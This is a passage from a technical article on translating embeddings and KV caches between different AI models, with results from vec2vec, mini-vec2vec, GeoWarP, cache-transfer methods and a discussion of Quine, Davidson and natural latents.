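| Cycle consistency | ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² | makes a round trip between the models return to its starting point, as a substitute for pairs |
| Vector space preservation | inconsistent dot products between pairs of vectors | keeps similar texts similar after translation |

The last loss helps prevent an error that the others can allow. Suppose the translator gave texts about cats the vectors for trucks, texts about dogs the vectors for cats, and texts about trucks the vectors for dogs. If the three subjects were equally common, each translation would look like a real vector, and the reverse translator could undo the exchange, like the system that swapped buses and trains in both directions. But the translated vectors for cats and dogs would be as far apart as the real vectors for trucks and cats, and this loss would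 penalise the change in distance.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on two non-overlapping sets of one million short texts from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Each of the two models embedded one set. To test vec2vec, they translated the vectors of new texts and searched for the nearest match among 8,192 real vectors from the target model. The share of correct matches, or *top-1 accuracy*, ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 across all twenty directions between five text models. The table compares some of these results with those for untranslated vectors.

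| Direction | Familiar texts, untranslated | Familiar texts, vec2vec | Medical records, untranslated | Medical records, vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to E5 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Granite to GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Stella to GTR | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| GTE to E5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| GTE to Stella | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In six of the twenty directions, vectors found the right match at least 99 per cent of the time without translation. These directions are between GTE, E5 and Stella, which all build on BERT, an earlier language model, and probably kept its orientation. On medical records, vec2vec made matching worse for some of these pairs, and the score for GTE to E5 fell from 0.98 to 0.54. The evidence for translation comes from the other fourteen directions, where untranslated vectors matched almost nothing.

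Training was also unreliable, and Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs. In a separate test with 15 random starts, 14 runs reached 80 per cent accuracy for two related models, but only 3 did for unrelated ones. This unreliability may also have affected the tests in which they removed one loss at a time. For translation from GTE to GTR, accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.00 when they removed cycle consistency, vector space preservation or the discriminators in the shared space, but it also fell to 0.00 when they didn't tune the training settings.

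Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, argue that results should be averaged over runs, since nobody can identify the best run without paired data. They measured the average share of wrong candidates that were closer to a translated vector than the right one was, where perfect matching scores 0 and chance scores 0.5. On Natural Questions, vec2vec, the method from Jha and colleagues, averaged 0.41 across runs. Jha and colleagues therefore showed that training can produce a good translator, but not that someone without paired data could tell when it had done so.

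Even imperfect translations can expose private text. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues, using only the translated embeddings, recovered information from up to 80 per cent of a sample of company emails.

### A close vector for the wrong record

When vec2vec translated vectors of medical records from GTR to E5, it found the right record only 1 per cent of the time. Yet the average cosine similarity between its translations and the correct vectors was 0.82, almost the same as the 0.83 on familiar texts.

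Both figures can be right because vectors from one model often have a large part in common. Suppose every record's vector has a common part of length 0.9 and an individual part of length about 0.44, at right angles to the common part and to every other record's individual part. Each vector then has a length of 1, and any two records' vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A translator that turned each record into a perfect vector for some other record would have an average cosine similarity of 0.81 but never identify the right record.

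Jha and colleagues compared vec2vec with optimal transport, a standard matching method, which they used to match GTR vectors to E5 vectors of the same medical records. Optimal transport's average cosine similarity was 0.93, higher than vec2vec's, but its accuracy was 0.00. It returns weighted averages of E5 vectors, which keep what the vectors have in common but blur what distinguishes them. vec2vec preserved some information about individual records, since the correct one ranked 1,414th on average out of 8,192, compared with about 4,096th by chance.

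Matching can also be excellent when cosine similarity is low. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) subtracts the average of each model's vectors before translating, which removes the part those vectors have in common. Its translations of familiar texts from GTR to E5 had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49 but an accuracy of 0.98. Without the common part, the vectors of unrelated texts have a similarity of around zero, so 0.49 is easily enough to identify the right one.

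vec2vec's losses on medical records may come from the way they crowd together. A translator trained on Wikipedia texts has to separate a question about football from one about chemistry. It gets little practice at separating two patients with similar notes.

### A simpler method, and one that works across modalities

Dar suspected that a plain linear map would be enough between text models, and that the hard part was finding some initial pairs. His method constructs them from the structure of the two spaces:

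1. Centre both sets of vectors and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Sort each set into 20 clusters and compute the similarities between the cluster centres. Then find the pairing π of A's clusters with B's that maximises Σ S_A(i, j) × S_B(π(i), π(j)), where S_A and S_B are the two tables of similarities.
3. Do this 30 times with new clusters, and use the matched centres as anchors for relative representations.
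4. Match each vector in A with the average of the 50 vectors in B that have the most similar relative representations, and fit a rotation or reflection to these makeshift pairs.
5. Apply the fitted map, look for better matches in B's space, and fit again, many times over.

With 60,000 texts, including those for testing, mini-vec2vec reached accuracies of 0.96 to 1.00 in all twenty directions. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Repeated runs of mini-vec2vec gave nearly identical results. Dar's results suggest that text models with different designs differ largely by a rotation or reflection, as Li and Ni's copies of one network did, although cosine similarities of around 0.5 leave much unexplained.

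For one pair of models, GTR and GTE, the method often reached a worse solution until Dar used 30 clusters instead of 20. Someone without any matched vectors from the two models might not have noticed the problem. Dar also tested the method only on Natural Questions, so it's unclear whether it would work better than vec2vec on medical records.

Schnaus and colleagues extended the approach to images and text in October 2026. Their method, GeoWarP, also starts by matching clusters, then alternates between pairing individual vectors and fitting a single rotation-like map. They applied it to seven vision models and three language models, using separate sets of images and captions from MS-COCO. The scores in the table are again the share of wrong candidates that were closer than the right one.

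| Method | Image–caption pairs used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | none | 0.5 |
| GeoWarP, captions from another collection | none | 0.236 |
| mini-vec2vec | none | 0.223 |
| GeoWarP | none | 0.154 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.0006 |

At a score of 0.154, about 150 of every 1,000 wrong captions are closer to an image than its own caption. The mapping is far from accurate enough to translate single images, but it carries information about broad categories. When Schnaus and colleagues mapped new photographs into a language model's space and looked for the nearest class name, they got 47.4 per cent right on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so guessing would give 10 per cent. Scores stayed much the same for most pairs of models when the captions came from another collection. This result is especially useful because no image in that test had a true caption for the method to find.

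GeoWarP's performance depended on how similar the two spaces were. Across models from seven scientific fields, CKA, a measure of that similarity, accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in GeoWarP's scores. But computing CKA requires paired data, so Schnaus and colleagues can't yet tell from unpaired vectors alone whether a translation will succeed. They also found that clusters matched across models more consistently than close neighbours did, which agrees with earlier comparisons of vision and language models.

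A few pairs help a great deal. In tests with one vision model and one language model, GeoWarP's error with up to 20 pairs was 14 to 28 times lower than the best competing method's. The competing methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's results with no pairs, and some never did. With 1,000 pairs, an ordinary fitted rotation had nearly as low an error as GeoWarP.

### When several translations fit equally well

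Dar's method assumes that the similarities between clusters are enough to identify the right pairing. This assumption fails if the structure has a symmetry, meaning that its points can be exchanged without changing any distance.

Suppose two systems both represent north, east, south and west as the corners of a square, in that order. A translator could map north to east, east to south, south to west and west to north, and still preserve every distance. A square has eight symmetries, four rotations (including the one that leaves it unchanged) and four reflections, so eight translators preserve the distances perfectly. Only one of them also preserves the meanings, and measuring the distances more precisely wouldn't help identify it.

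The same argument applies to any structure. If f is the correct translator and g is a symmetry of the source system, then applying g and then f preserves the same distances as applying f alone. vec2vec's other losses can't distinguish these two translators when the four directions are equally common, because the translated vectors still have the right distribution and the reverse translator can undo the exchange. Similarly, Alice and Bob never ran into a contradiction even though their words for left and right were swapped.

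Knowing a few pairs of matching vectors removes the ambiguity. Once we know which of B's vectors stands for north, only the correct translator and one that swaps east and west remain. A second pair, for east, shows which is correct. Additional structure can also narrow the options without any pairs. If both systems also represent polar bears and place them closer to north than to any other direction, only the same two translators remain.

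Real collections of text contain so many unequal relations that an exact symmetry is unlikely. But different models agree only approximately, so a near-symmetry can cause an error. In the next example, both systems have the same distance between left and right, and their distances to a third item, a cup, differ slightly.

| Distance | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| left to cup | 1.00 | 1.03 |
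| right to cup | 1.02 | 1.01 |

The correct translation has mismatches of 0.03 and 0.01, totaling 0.04. Swapping left and right gives mismatches of 0.01 and 0.01, totaling 0.02, so a program that looks for the best structural fit would choose the swap. More data corrects this kind of error only if it adds relations on which the two models agree.

### Whose space is the shared space?

Relative representations use coordinates that belong to neither model, but someone still has to choose the anchors. With the dog as the only anchor in system A, the cat at (3, 1) and another item at (1, 3) would have the same description, 0.89. The original study recommends anchors from every class for classification tasks. The choice of anchors can also favour one model. If one model distinguishes all the anchors and the other gives them nearly identical vectors, each of the second model's descriptions will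 be a list of nearly identical numbers, even for items that it represents in detail.

mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP seem less neutral, because they move one model's vectors into the other's space. But a pure rotation changes only coordinates, so it isn't assimilation, and the reverse rotation works equally well in the other direction.

vec2vec treats the two models equally in its design, since each has its own adapters and the losses apply in both directions. Jha and colleagues call the shared space universal, but they trained a separate translator for each of the ten pairs of models. Every pair therefore had a shared space of its own, and the experiments don't show that all five models fit into one. Dar also points out that methods with a third space can change the geometry of the vectors they move there, which a rotation cannot do.

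A map's flexibility matters most when one model makes a distinction that the other lacks. Suppose model A gives horses and donkeys distinct vectors, while model B gives them nearly the same one. A rotation would keep A's two vectors apart, possibly in places that B never uses. A more flexible map fitted to B's vectors would put them in the same place. Two of vec2vec's losses conflict here, because the adversarial loss rewards translations that look like B's vectors, while the cycle-consistency loss requires that translating back to A recover the difference. The translator might preserve the difference in small variations that represent something else, or nothing, in B.

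Results can also depend on which model is the target. Jha and colleagues translated between Granite, a text model, and CLIP, which accepts only short texts. Translations matched the right text 72 per cent of the time from CLIP to Granite, compared with 35 per cent from Granite to CLIP. CLIP may give long passages such similar vectors that even a good translation is often closest to the wrong one. Translation doesn't change Granite's vectors, so they keep any distinctions that are lost in translating to CLIP.

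## Can different language models pass each other their internal states?

A text embedding is a single vector, but a language model's working state contains separate vectors for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Researchers have begun to convert one model's state into a form another model can use, so that the second can continue from what the first has processed without receiving a written message.

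### What a KV cache holds

When a language model reads a text, each attention layer compares the current token's *query* vector with the *key* vectors of that token and the ones before it. The better a key matches, the more of that token's *value* vector the layer adds to its result:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d is the number of coordinates in a key, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The model reuses the keys and values when it processes later tokens, so it stores them in its *KV cache*. According to Liu, the model first fills the cache for the whole prompt in parallel, then adds an entry for each token it generates.

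These caches are large. Even Qwen3-4B, a small open model, stores 73,728 numbers for every token, because each of its 36 layers keeps eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each.

The rotation example shows what happens if a model receives keys in the wrong coordinates. Suppose B uses the query (−1, 3) to look for an animal. Its own keys for the cat, (−1, 3), and the truck, (1, −2), give dot products of 10 and −7, so nearly all the weight goes to the cat. With A's keys, (3, 1) and (−2, −1), the dot products are 0 and −1, and the truck gets about a third of the weight. The values would also be in A's coordinates, which B's later layers haven't learned to use.

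Caches from different models usually differ in shape as well. The table lists the main differences and how a translator can handle them, using the design that *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested on several pairs of models.

| Difference | Why the cache doesn't fit | What the translator does |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | A 36-layer cache has no one-to-one match with 28 layers | Pairs layers at the same relative depth, such as 18 of 36 with 14 of 28 |
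| Number and size of keys | The vectors don't fit the receiver's slots | Changes their size, and reuses or drops some if the numbers differ |
| Position | Models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its place in the text, and their conventions differ | Undoes the sender's rotation and applies the receiver's |
| Tokenizer | One model may split a word that the other keeps whole | Compares only tokens that end at the same character during training |
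| Learned features | The same coordinates have different uses | Learns a conversion from examples |

### From one model's cache to another's answer

In one of their tests, Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen3-4B as the receiver. A transfer works like this:

1. The sender reads a question, for example a school maths problem, and fills its cache. It doesn't write anything.
2. The translator removes the sender's position rotations from the keys.
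3. Small neural networks convert the keys and values, token by token. Each of the receiver's 288 *KV groups* (eight in each of 36 layers) has its own pair of networks, one for keys and one for values, and a learned gate that scales their output.
4. The translator adds the receiver's position rotations and places the result in the receiver's cache.
5. The receiver gets a short instruction to answer and generates a solution, attending to the converted cache as if it had read the question itself.

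Training updates only the translator and leaves both language models frozen. In the first stage, reconstruction, both models process the same general texts, and the translator learns to convert the sender's cache into the receiver's own cache for that text, minimising the squared differences between the two. This needs paired data, but any text will do. The translator then trains on maths and science questions with worked solutions, which the receiver generated earlier when given the correct answers. The receiver gets both the question and the translated cache in about half of these exercises, and only the cache in the rest.

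Cache-to-Cache, a 2025 method that many of these studies use as a baseline, also projects the sender's states into the receiver's format, but it combines them with the receiver's own cache for the same input. It was designed to add the sender's interpretation of a text to the receiver's own, so its performance doesn't show whether the sender's cache alone could convey information about a text that the receiver hasn't processed.

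### What a visible question can hide

A receiver that can read the question may hardly need the cache. Chen and colleagues showed this by having Qwen3-4B send its cache to a copy of itself, which requires no translation, and setting most of the 288 KV groups to zero. When the receiver could see the question, it solved 88.3 per cent of the school maths problems in GSM8K with only 10 groups, and 91.7 per cent with all of them. Ten groups chosen at random did equally well. Without the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups. It reached 83.4 per cent with 250 groups and 88.0 per cent with all 288.

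The next table shows why the choice of test matters. The cache had to convey the question only in the last column. The receiver is always Qwen3-4B, and MMLU-Redux is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that the translator was not trained on.

| Sender | Test | Question, no sender | Question and text message | Question and cache | Cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 82.4% | 89.4% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
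| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 44.2% | 63.2% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Redux | 65.0% | 79.4% | 77.9% | 77.1% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 82.4% | 72.3% | 90.4% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 44.2% | 46.2% | 79.6% | 54.4% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU-Redux | 65.0% | 66.0% | 74.5% | 55.7% |

When the receiver could see the question, it scored almost equally well on GSM8K with either sender. When it had only the cache, its score with Qwen3-8B hardly changed, but its score with Mistral, which comes from a different model family, fell by 25 points to 65 per cent. The receiver could not have reached that score by guessing, so the translator clearly conveyed a lot between families. Cache-to-Cache did much worse without the question, scoring 0.4 per cent on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B as the sender and 2.7 per cent with Mistral, as one would expect of a method that relies on shared input.

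The improvement over a receiver working alone is harder to interpret. In the pruning experiment, Qwen3-4B scored 91.7 per cent on GSM8K with the question and its own cache, almost the same as with the larger model's translated cache, so the larger model may have contributed little to the gain. Chen and colleagues warn that their scores for the receiver alone come from separate runs. The translator was also trained on this kind of problem.

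The comparison with text has a similar weakness when the receiver can't see the question. With messages from Qwen3-8B, the receiver scored only 25.2 per cent on MMLU-Redux, about the level of guessing, probably because the messages left out the question or its answer options. Forwarding the question would have been an easy fix. Mistral's written messages worked better and outscored the cache on all three tests that the translator hadn't trained on, with 61.5 per cent against 55.7 on MMLU-Redux.

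A high score could also mean that the cache conveyed the answer instead of the question, since the sender may start working out an answer while reading. Another of their experiments makes this less likely. Two senders each read a document before anyone had asked a question. The receiver then got the question and some irrelevant documents, so the supporting evidence could come only from the two caches. With Qwen3-8B senders and a Qwen3-4B receiver, 56.0 per cent of answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 35.9 per cent when the receiver read all the documents itself. The caches must have conveyed facts from the documents, although task-specific training probably explains some of the improvement.

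Sending the cache also avoids the computation needed to write and reread a message. With the question visible, Chen and colleagues estimate about 8 trillion operations per answer for the transfer from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B, against 34 trillion for text. These estimates leave out the translator and the data transfer. The caches took up 27 to 30 megabytes per example and the text messages only 3 to 4 kilobytes, so a slow connection could cancel the benefit. People also cannot read the caches directly.

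### Inserting a cache without a translator

Some models in the same family have caches of identical shape. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B both have 36 layers with eight keys of 128 numbers each, while Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-0.6B have 28 such layers. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, inserted one model's cache directly into another, with no training at all. His method, CacheFuse, mixes the caches of two models that have read the same prompt:

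mixed cache = θ × sender's cache + (1 − θ) × receiver's cache

At θ = 1, the sender's cache completely replaces the receiver's. The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Sender and receiver | Receiver alone | Sender's cache only | Best mixture | Text hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 4B | 87.0% | 83.5% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
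| 4B to 8B | 91.2% | 39.2% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| 1.7B to 0.6B | 52.7% | 24.4% | 61.1% | 59.4% |
| 0.6B to 1.7B | 73.9% | 23.7% | 74.7% | 70.3% |

The 4B model could use the 8B model's cache almost as well as its own, but the 8B model did badly with the 4B model's cache. The two smallest models couldn't use each other's caches at all. Caches with the same shape can therefore still have incompatible coordinates. The difference between the two directions also suggests that the mismatch isn't just a rotation, which would affect both directions equally.

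The mixtures show that another model's cache can help even when it is useless by itself. For the transfer from 1.7B to 0.6B, the best mixture contained 20 per cent of the sender's cache and raised accuracy by more than 8 points. But this receiver had read the question, so the gain doesn't show that the cache conveyed the question. The table also gives results for whichever of nine proportions scored best on the test itself. When Khare chose the proportion for the 8B-to-4B transfer on separate training questions, the result was only slightly lower, at 91.2 per cent.

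In the 8B-to-4B transfer on ARC-Challenge, CacheFuse produced the first word of an answer in 0.12 seconds, compared with 1.47 seconds when the sender wrote a text hint first. Finishing the answer took 2.6 seconds with CacheFuse and 3.9 seconds with the hint. Khare instructed the sender to write only one sentence of background and not to give the answer, so more informative hints might have led to higher scores.

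### Models that hold different evidence

In many practical uses, each model has information that the other doesn't. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with pairs of models drawn from Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both models receive the question, but each gets only part of the evidence. The paper's translator, XKV, makes a short summary of both caches and uses it to adjust the receiver's cache. The summary therefore depends on what information the receiver already has, whereas a sender writing a message without access to the receiver's cache would have to guess this.

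The next table gives the average scores over five question-answering collections, with the scores for text messages in brackets.

| Sender | Qwen receiver | Gemma receiver | Llama receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51.2 (45.4) | 43.0 (43.0) | 62.7 (56.3) |
| Gemma | 51.3 (45.9) | 43.2 (40.4) | 62.2 (55.8) |
| Llama | 52.9 (49.3) | 43.0 (44.3) | 62.0 (59.4) |

XKV beat text for seven of the nine pairs and tied for another. It took an average of 0.17 seconds per example and was 6.8 times as fast as text.

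Llama, the largest model, was the best sender for every receiver when the models exchanged text messages, but the choice of sender made almost no difference with XKV. Perhaps even the smallest model encodes the evidence well enough for a translator to extract it. But XKV learns from correct answers, so it may also have learned to adjust the receiver's cache in ways that help with these questions whatever the sender has read. The main comparison can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include a receiver working alone. A good test would be to give the receiver a cache from a sender that had read the wrong evidence.

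Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, worked with somewhat larger models from the same three families. Their method chooses among several translators for each token. Averaged over the six pairings of different models, accuracy on multiple-choice and yes–no questions was 57.6 per cent, or 95 per cent of what the target models achieved by reading the context themselves. Some losses were much larger. From Gemma to Llama, for example, accuracy on medical research questions fell from 71.7 to 44.3 per cent. After translation, the target model also rebuilds its own context cache in a step called context replay, which makes it harder to tell how much of the final cache came from the translation.

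Lee and colleagues also studied which layers are best to translate. An error in an early layer passes through all the later ones, each of which may enlarge it. If each layer can increase an error by at most a fraction δ, the error can be up to (1 + δ)ⁿ times as large after n more layers. With δ at 0.1, that limit is about 2.6 times after 10 layers and 17 times after 30. Translating only late layers avoids this growth but leaves fewer layers to correct the error. In a small test with GPT-2, an older language model, the loss was lowest when they translated the middle layers.

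### One shared space for many models

Ten models would need 90 one-way translators to pass caches directly between every pair, but only 20 adapters if each model had one into a shared space and one out of it. The shared space saves nothing for small groups, since three models need six translators or six adapters. But adding an eleventh model would require 20 new translators and only two new adapters.

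Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Wormhole*, a different team from the one behind XKV, built such a space for models that accept both images and text. Messages go through four steps:

1. The sender reads its prompt and continues for several steps without choosing words, by feeding its last internal vector back in as the next input.
2. The sender's encoder compresses these vectors into a message of fixed size.
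3. A linear map converts the message into the shared coordinates, and another converts it into the receiver's.
4. The receiver's decoder writes the message into the positions where the vectors for an image would normally go.

The message therefore isn't a KV cache. The image positions are useful because the receiver has already learned to take in vectors there that don't correspond to words.

Each model trains its encoder and decoder separately from the other models. It reads a short text, then receives the same content through the image positions, and the encoder and decoder learn to make the model's internal state and predictions match in both cases. The models need a common set of texts only for fitting the linear maps. One model serves as the reference, and its coordinates become the shared space. Ten models would need ten encoder–decoder pairs and 18 linear maps, two for each model except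 the reference.

The experiments used four models, from the Qwen, Gemma, SmolVLM and LFM families, in teams whose members planned, criticised, refined and judged a solution. Across six teams and nine benchmarks in maths, science, medicine, common sense and programming, accuracy averaged 6.0 points higher than with text messages, and the teams were 1.69 times as fast. Every agent also had its own task prompt, so these gains don't show how much of a problem's content the messages could convey. A separate test gives better evidence about content, using messages between Qwen and Gemma about texts that the system hadn't trained on. A message about a text reproduced the effect of reading it better than a message about a different text did.

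Lee and colleagues tested another shared space, this one for KV caches. Accuracy was 0 per cent from Gemma to Llama and from Gemma to Qwen. This is weak evidence against shared spaces in general, because accuracy was also 0 per cent from Llama to another copy of Llama. The test included yes–no questions, so a score of zero suggests that the receiver wasn't producing valid answers.

### Whose concepts set the terms?

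Chen and colleagues' reconstruction training teaches a translator to produce the cache that the receiver would have computed for itself, so the training preserves only distinctions that both models make. As with single embeddings, the translator merges horses and donkeys if only the sender distinguishes them. If only the receiver distinguishes them, with horses at 0 and donkeys at 1 on some coordinate, the sender's cache doesn't indicate which value is right. The translator's error is then lowest when it outputs the average, which is 0.5 if the two animals are equally common.

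Training on answers aims for the right output rather than a match with the receiver's internal state, much as action matching differs from belief matching. A distinction that only the sender makes can then survive if it helps the receiver answer better, though the receiver's existing abilities still limit what it can use. Chen and colleagues also had the receiver write the practice solutions, partly to avoid teaching it another model's wording or style of reasoning. One risk of training on answers alone is that a fitted layer can produce the right outputs from unrelated inputs, as Smith and colleagues found with their coloured squares. The results on new kinds of question, with only the cache available, are good evidence that this isn't all that happened here.

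These translators thus convert messages into the receiver's representations without making the sender itself more like the receiver. Both models' weights stay the same, and the sender still makes distinctions that its translated messages may lose.

A shared space can introduce a third model's concepts into a translation. In *Vision Wormhole*, the maps into the shared space learn to reproduce the messages of a reference model. If the sender and receiver both distinguish horses from donkeys but the reference model doesn't, mapping into the shared space may remove that distinction, which a direct translator would have kept.

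## Which concepts are guaranteed to translate, and which may not?

A translator may lose the difference between horses and donkeys because it was poorly trained, or because the receiving model has no corresponding distinction. Long before modern neural networks, philosophers argued about whether a translation can be uniquely right and whether translation could fail completely. More recently, a theorem has given conditions under which one system's concept must be recoverable from another's, and researchers have begun to look for concepts that only one of two models has.

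### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", then points at other things, asks "gavagai?" and notes when the speaker agrees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine's problem is that a second linguist could translate the word as "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an ear attached to it, so the speaker's answers fit both translations equally well.

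To test whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", the linguist could point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the words the linguist translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so a yes would fit both translations. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this kind of test. Christopher Hookway and others replied that some alternative translation, however unnatural, would always fit the evidence.

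Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. This conclusion depends on his premise that only observable behaviour could settle what a speaker means. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody infers from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that the choice between translations would remain open even after someone had settled on a complete theory of nature. He still thought translation was possible in practice, since a linguist has good practical reasons to prefer "rabbit".

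Quine was writing about human speakers, so his argument applies to trained networks only by analogy. The analogy fits belief matching closely. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" are true in exactly the same situations, so if speakers used them accordingly, a listener would form the same beliefs from either message, and the two would match perfectly. The analogy is weaker when researchers can inspect the networks, because Quine's linguist couldn't look inside the speaker's head. Some ambiguity can remain even then. For example, eight different translators preserve every distance between the four compass directions.

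### Could a system be wholly untranslatable?

Quine worried that too many translations work. Davidson (1973), in *On the very idea of a conceptual scheme*, considers the opposite possibility, that people might think so differently that no translation works. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he associates each conceptual scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another. A different scheme would then need a language that we couldn't translate into ours, and he argues that this idea makes no sense.

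Davidson argues that an interpreter can connect a stranger's sentences with the surroundings only by assuming that most of what the stranger believes is true. The interpreter has no reason to treat the sounds as a language unless this works, in which case translation has already begun. If translation fails only in part, he argues, nothing would settle whether the two speakers differ in their concepts or only in their beliefs. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) replies that Davidson equivocates, and uses his own work to construct cases where there are alternative conceptual schemes but no untranslatable languages.

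Applied to AI systems, Davidson's argument implies that if nobody could translate any of a system's states, we would have no grounds for calling them concepts. That seems too strong for artificial agents, because their success at a task is separate evidence that their messages carry information. Levy and colleagues' receivers usually picked the right photograph, whether or not anyone could translate the senders' messages. For models that learn from similar data, translation is also more likely to fail partially than completely, and Davidson's argument doesn't rule out partial failure.

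### What every adequate model must contain

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from another of Quine's points, that two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures. They ask when an agent can be sure that its concept is recoverable from another agent's concepts, whatever those are.

Their agents are also called Alice and Bob, but have nothing to do with the pair who swapped "left" and "right". Each learns a probabilistic model of the same data. A *latent* is a hidden variable that a model uses to explain what it observes, such as the temperature behind several thermometer readings. The theorem makes three assumptions:

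- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the data, X₁ and X₂.
- They agree on how to divide the data into these parts.
- Each agent's latent accounts for all the dependence between the parts.

The last assumption is called *mediation*. A latent Λ mediates if, for each of its values λ,

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ)

so that anyone who knows λ learns nothing more about one part from the other. For example, the bias of a loaded die mediates between two sets of rolls. *Redundancy* means that each part is enough to determine the latent, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ with Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any patch shows it. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions.

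If Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates, Bob's determines hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but when both conditions hold exactly there is also a short argument in words:

1. Fix a value of Bob's latent. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. Anything computed from X₁ alone is therefore independent of anything computed from X₂ alone, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent.
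3. Both of these equal Alice's latent, so they always agree.
4. Suppose that Alice's latent could still be either red, with probability p, or green, with probability r. By independence, f₁(X₁) would be red while f₂(X₂) was green with probability p × r. That is more than zero, which contradicts step 3.
5. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

Redundancy is also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, which mediates trivially because once he knows X₁, X₂ gives no further information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Redundancy means that both conditions hold.

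A reader pointed out in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* that this half of the theorem must assume that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise a constant would qualify, since anyone can translate a variable that never changes. A latent that fails the conditions may still translate in a particular case, for example if Bob uses the same one.

### Colour and a coin's exact bias

Suppose a lamp is either red or green. Two sensors each record its colour correctly, and each adds a random digit of its own. X₁ is the first sensor's record, made up of the colour and its digit, and X₂ is the second sensor's.

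| Alice's latent | Mediates? | Redundant? | Must Bob's latent determine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | yes | yes |
| Colour and first digit | yes | no | no, because Bob may keep only the colour |
| First digit | no | no | no |
| A constant | no | yes | yes, but it carries no information |

Bob's latent might be the colour alone, or the colour with one or both digits. Alice can recover the colour from any of these. If Bob's latent is also natural, translation works in both directions and the two latents differ only in their labels.

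Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents would still have to match the labels and work out which words refer to which latents. The theorem also doesn't resolve Quine's question of whether a word refers to a rabbit or to an undetached rabbit part, because the presence of each determines the presence of the other, so the two count as the same latent.

The exact bias of a coin has no such guarantee. Suppose Alice's latent is the coin's probability of heads, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the data are two batches of 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the batches, because once you know it, the first batch doesn't help you predict the second. But it isn't redundant, since 1,000 flips determine the bias only to within about 0.03. If Bob's latent is the record of the first batch, Alice can't recover the exact bias from it.

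A coarser fact about the coin does translate, at least approximately. The median of a batch shows whether heads or tails came up more often, and the two batches usually have the same median. Wentworth and Lorell measure the remaining uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The median is in real doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which covers 6 per cent of the possible values.

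The approximate version of the theorem limits how uncertain Alice's latent Λ′ can be for someone who knows Bob's latent Λ:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

H is entropy. The mediation error ε_med is a KL divergence that measures how much the parts still depend on each other once Λ is known. The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty about Λ′ that can remain after seeing only one part. If Bob's latent is the exact bias, ε_med is 0 and the limit is 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

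The median still isn't a natural latent, because it mediates poorly. Batches with 510 and 990 heads have the same median but lead to very different predictions for the next batch. Alice could instead sort the bias into ten bands, which would predict much better, but the batches could then disagree at nine boundaries instead of one. *USD500 bounty problem*, an online discussion of natural latents, suggests a similar compromise of keeping the first binary digit of a latent and discarding the noisier ones.

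Physics has better examples, such as the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which comes close to satisfying both conditions. Any moderately large region of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motions of molecules in two distant regions are nearly independent.

### Do real systems meet the assumptions?

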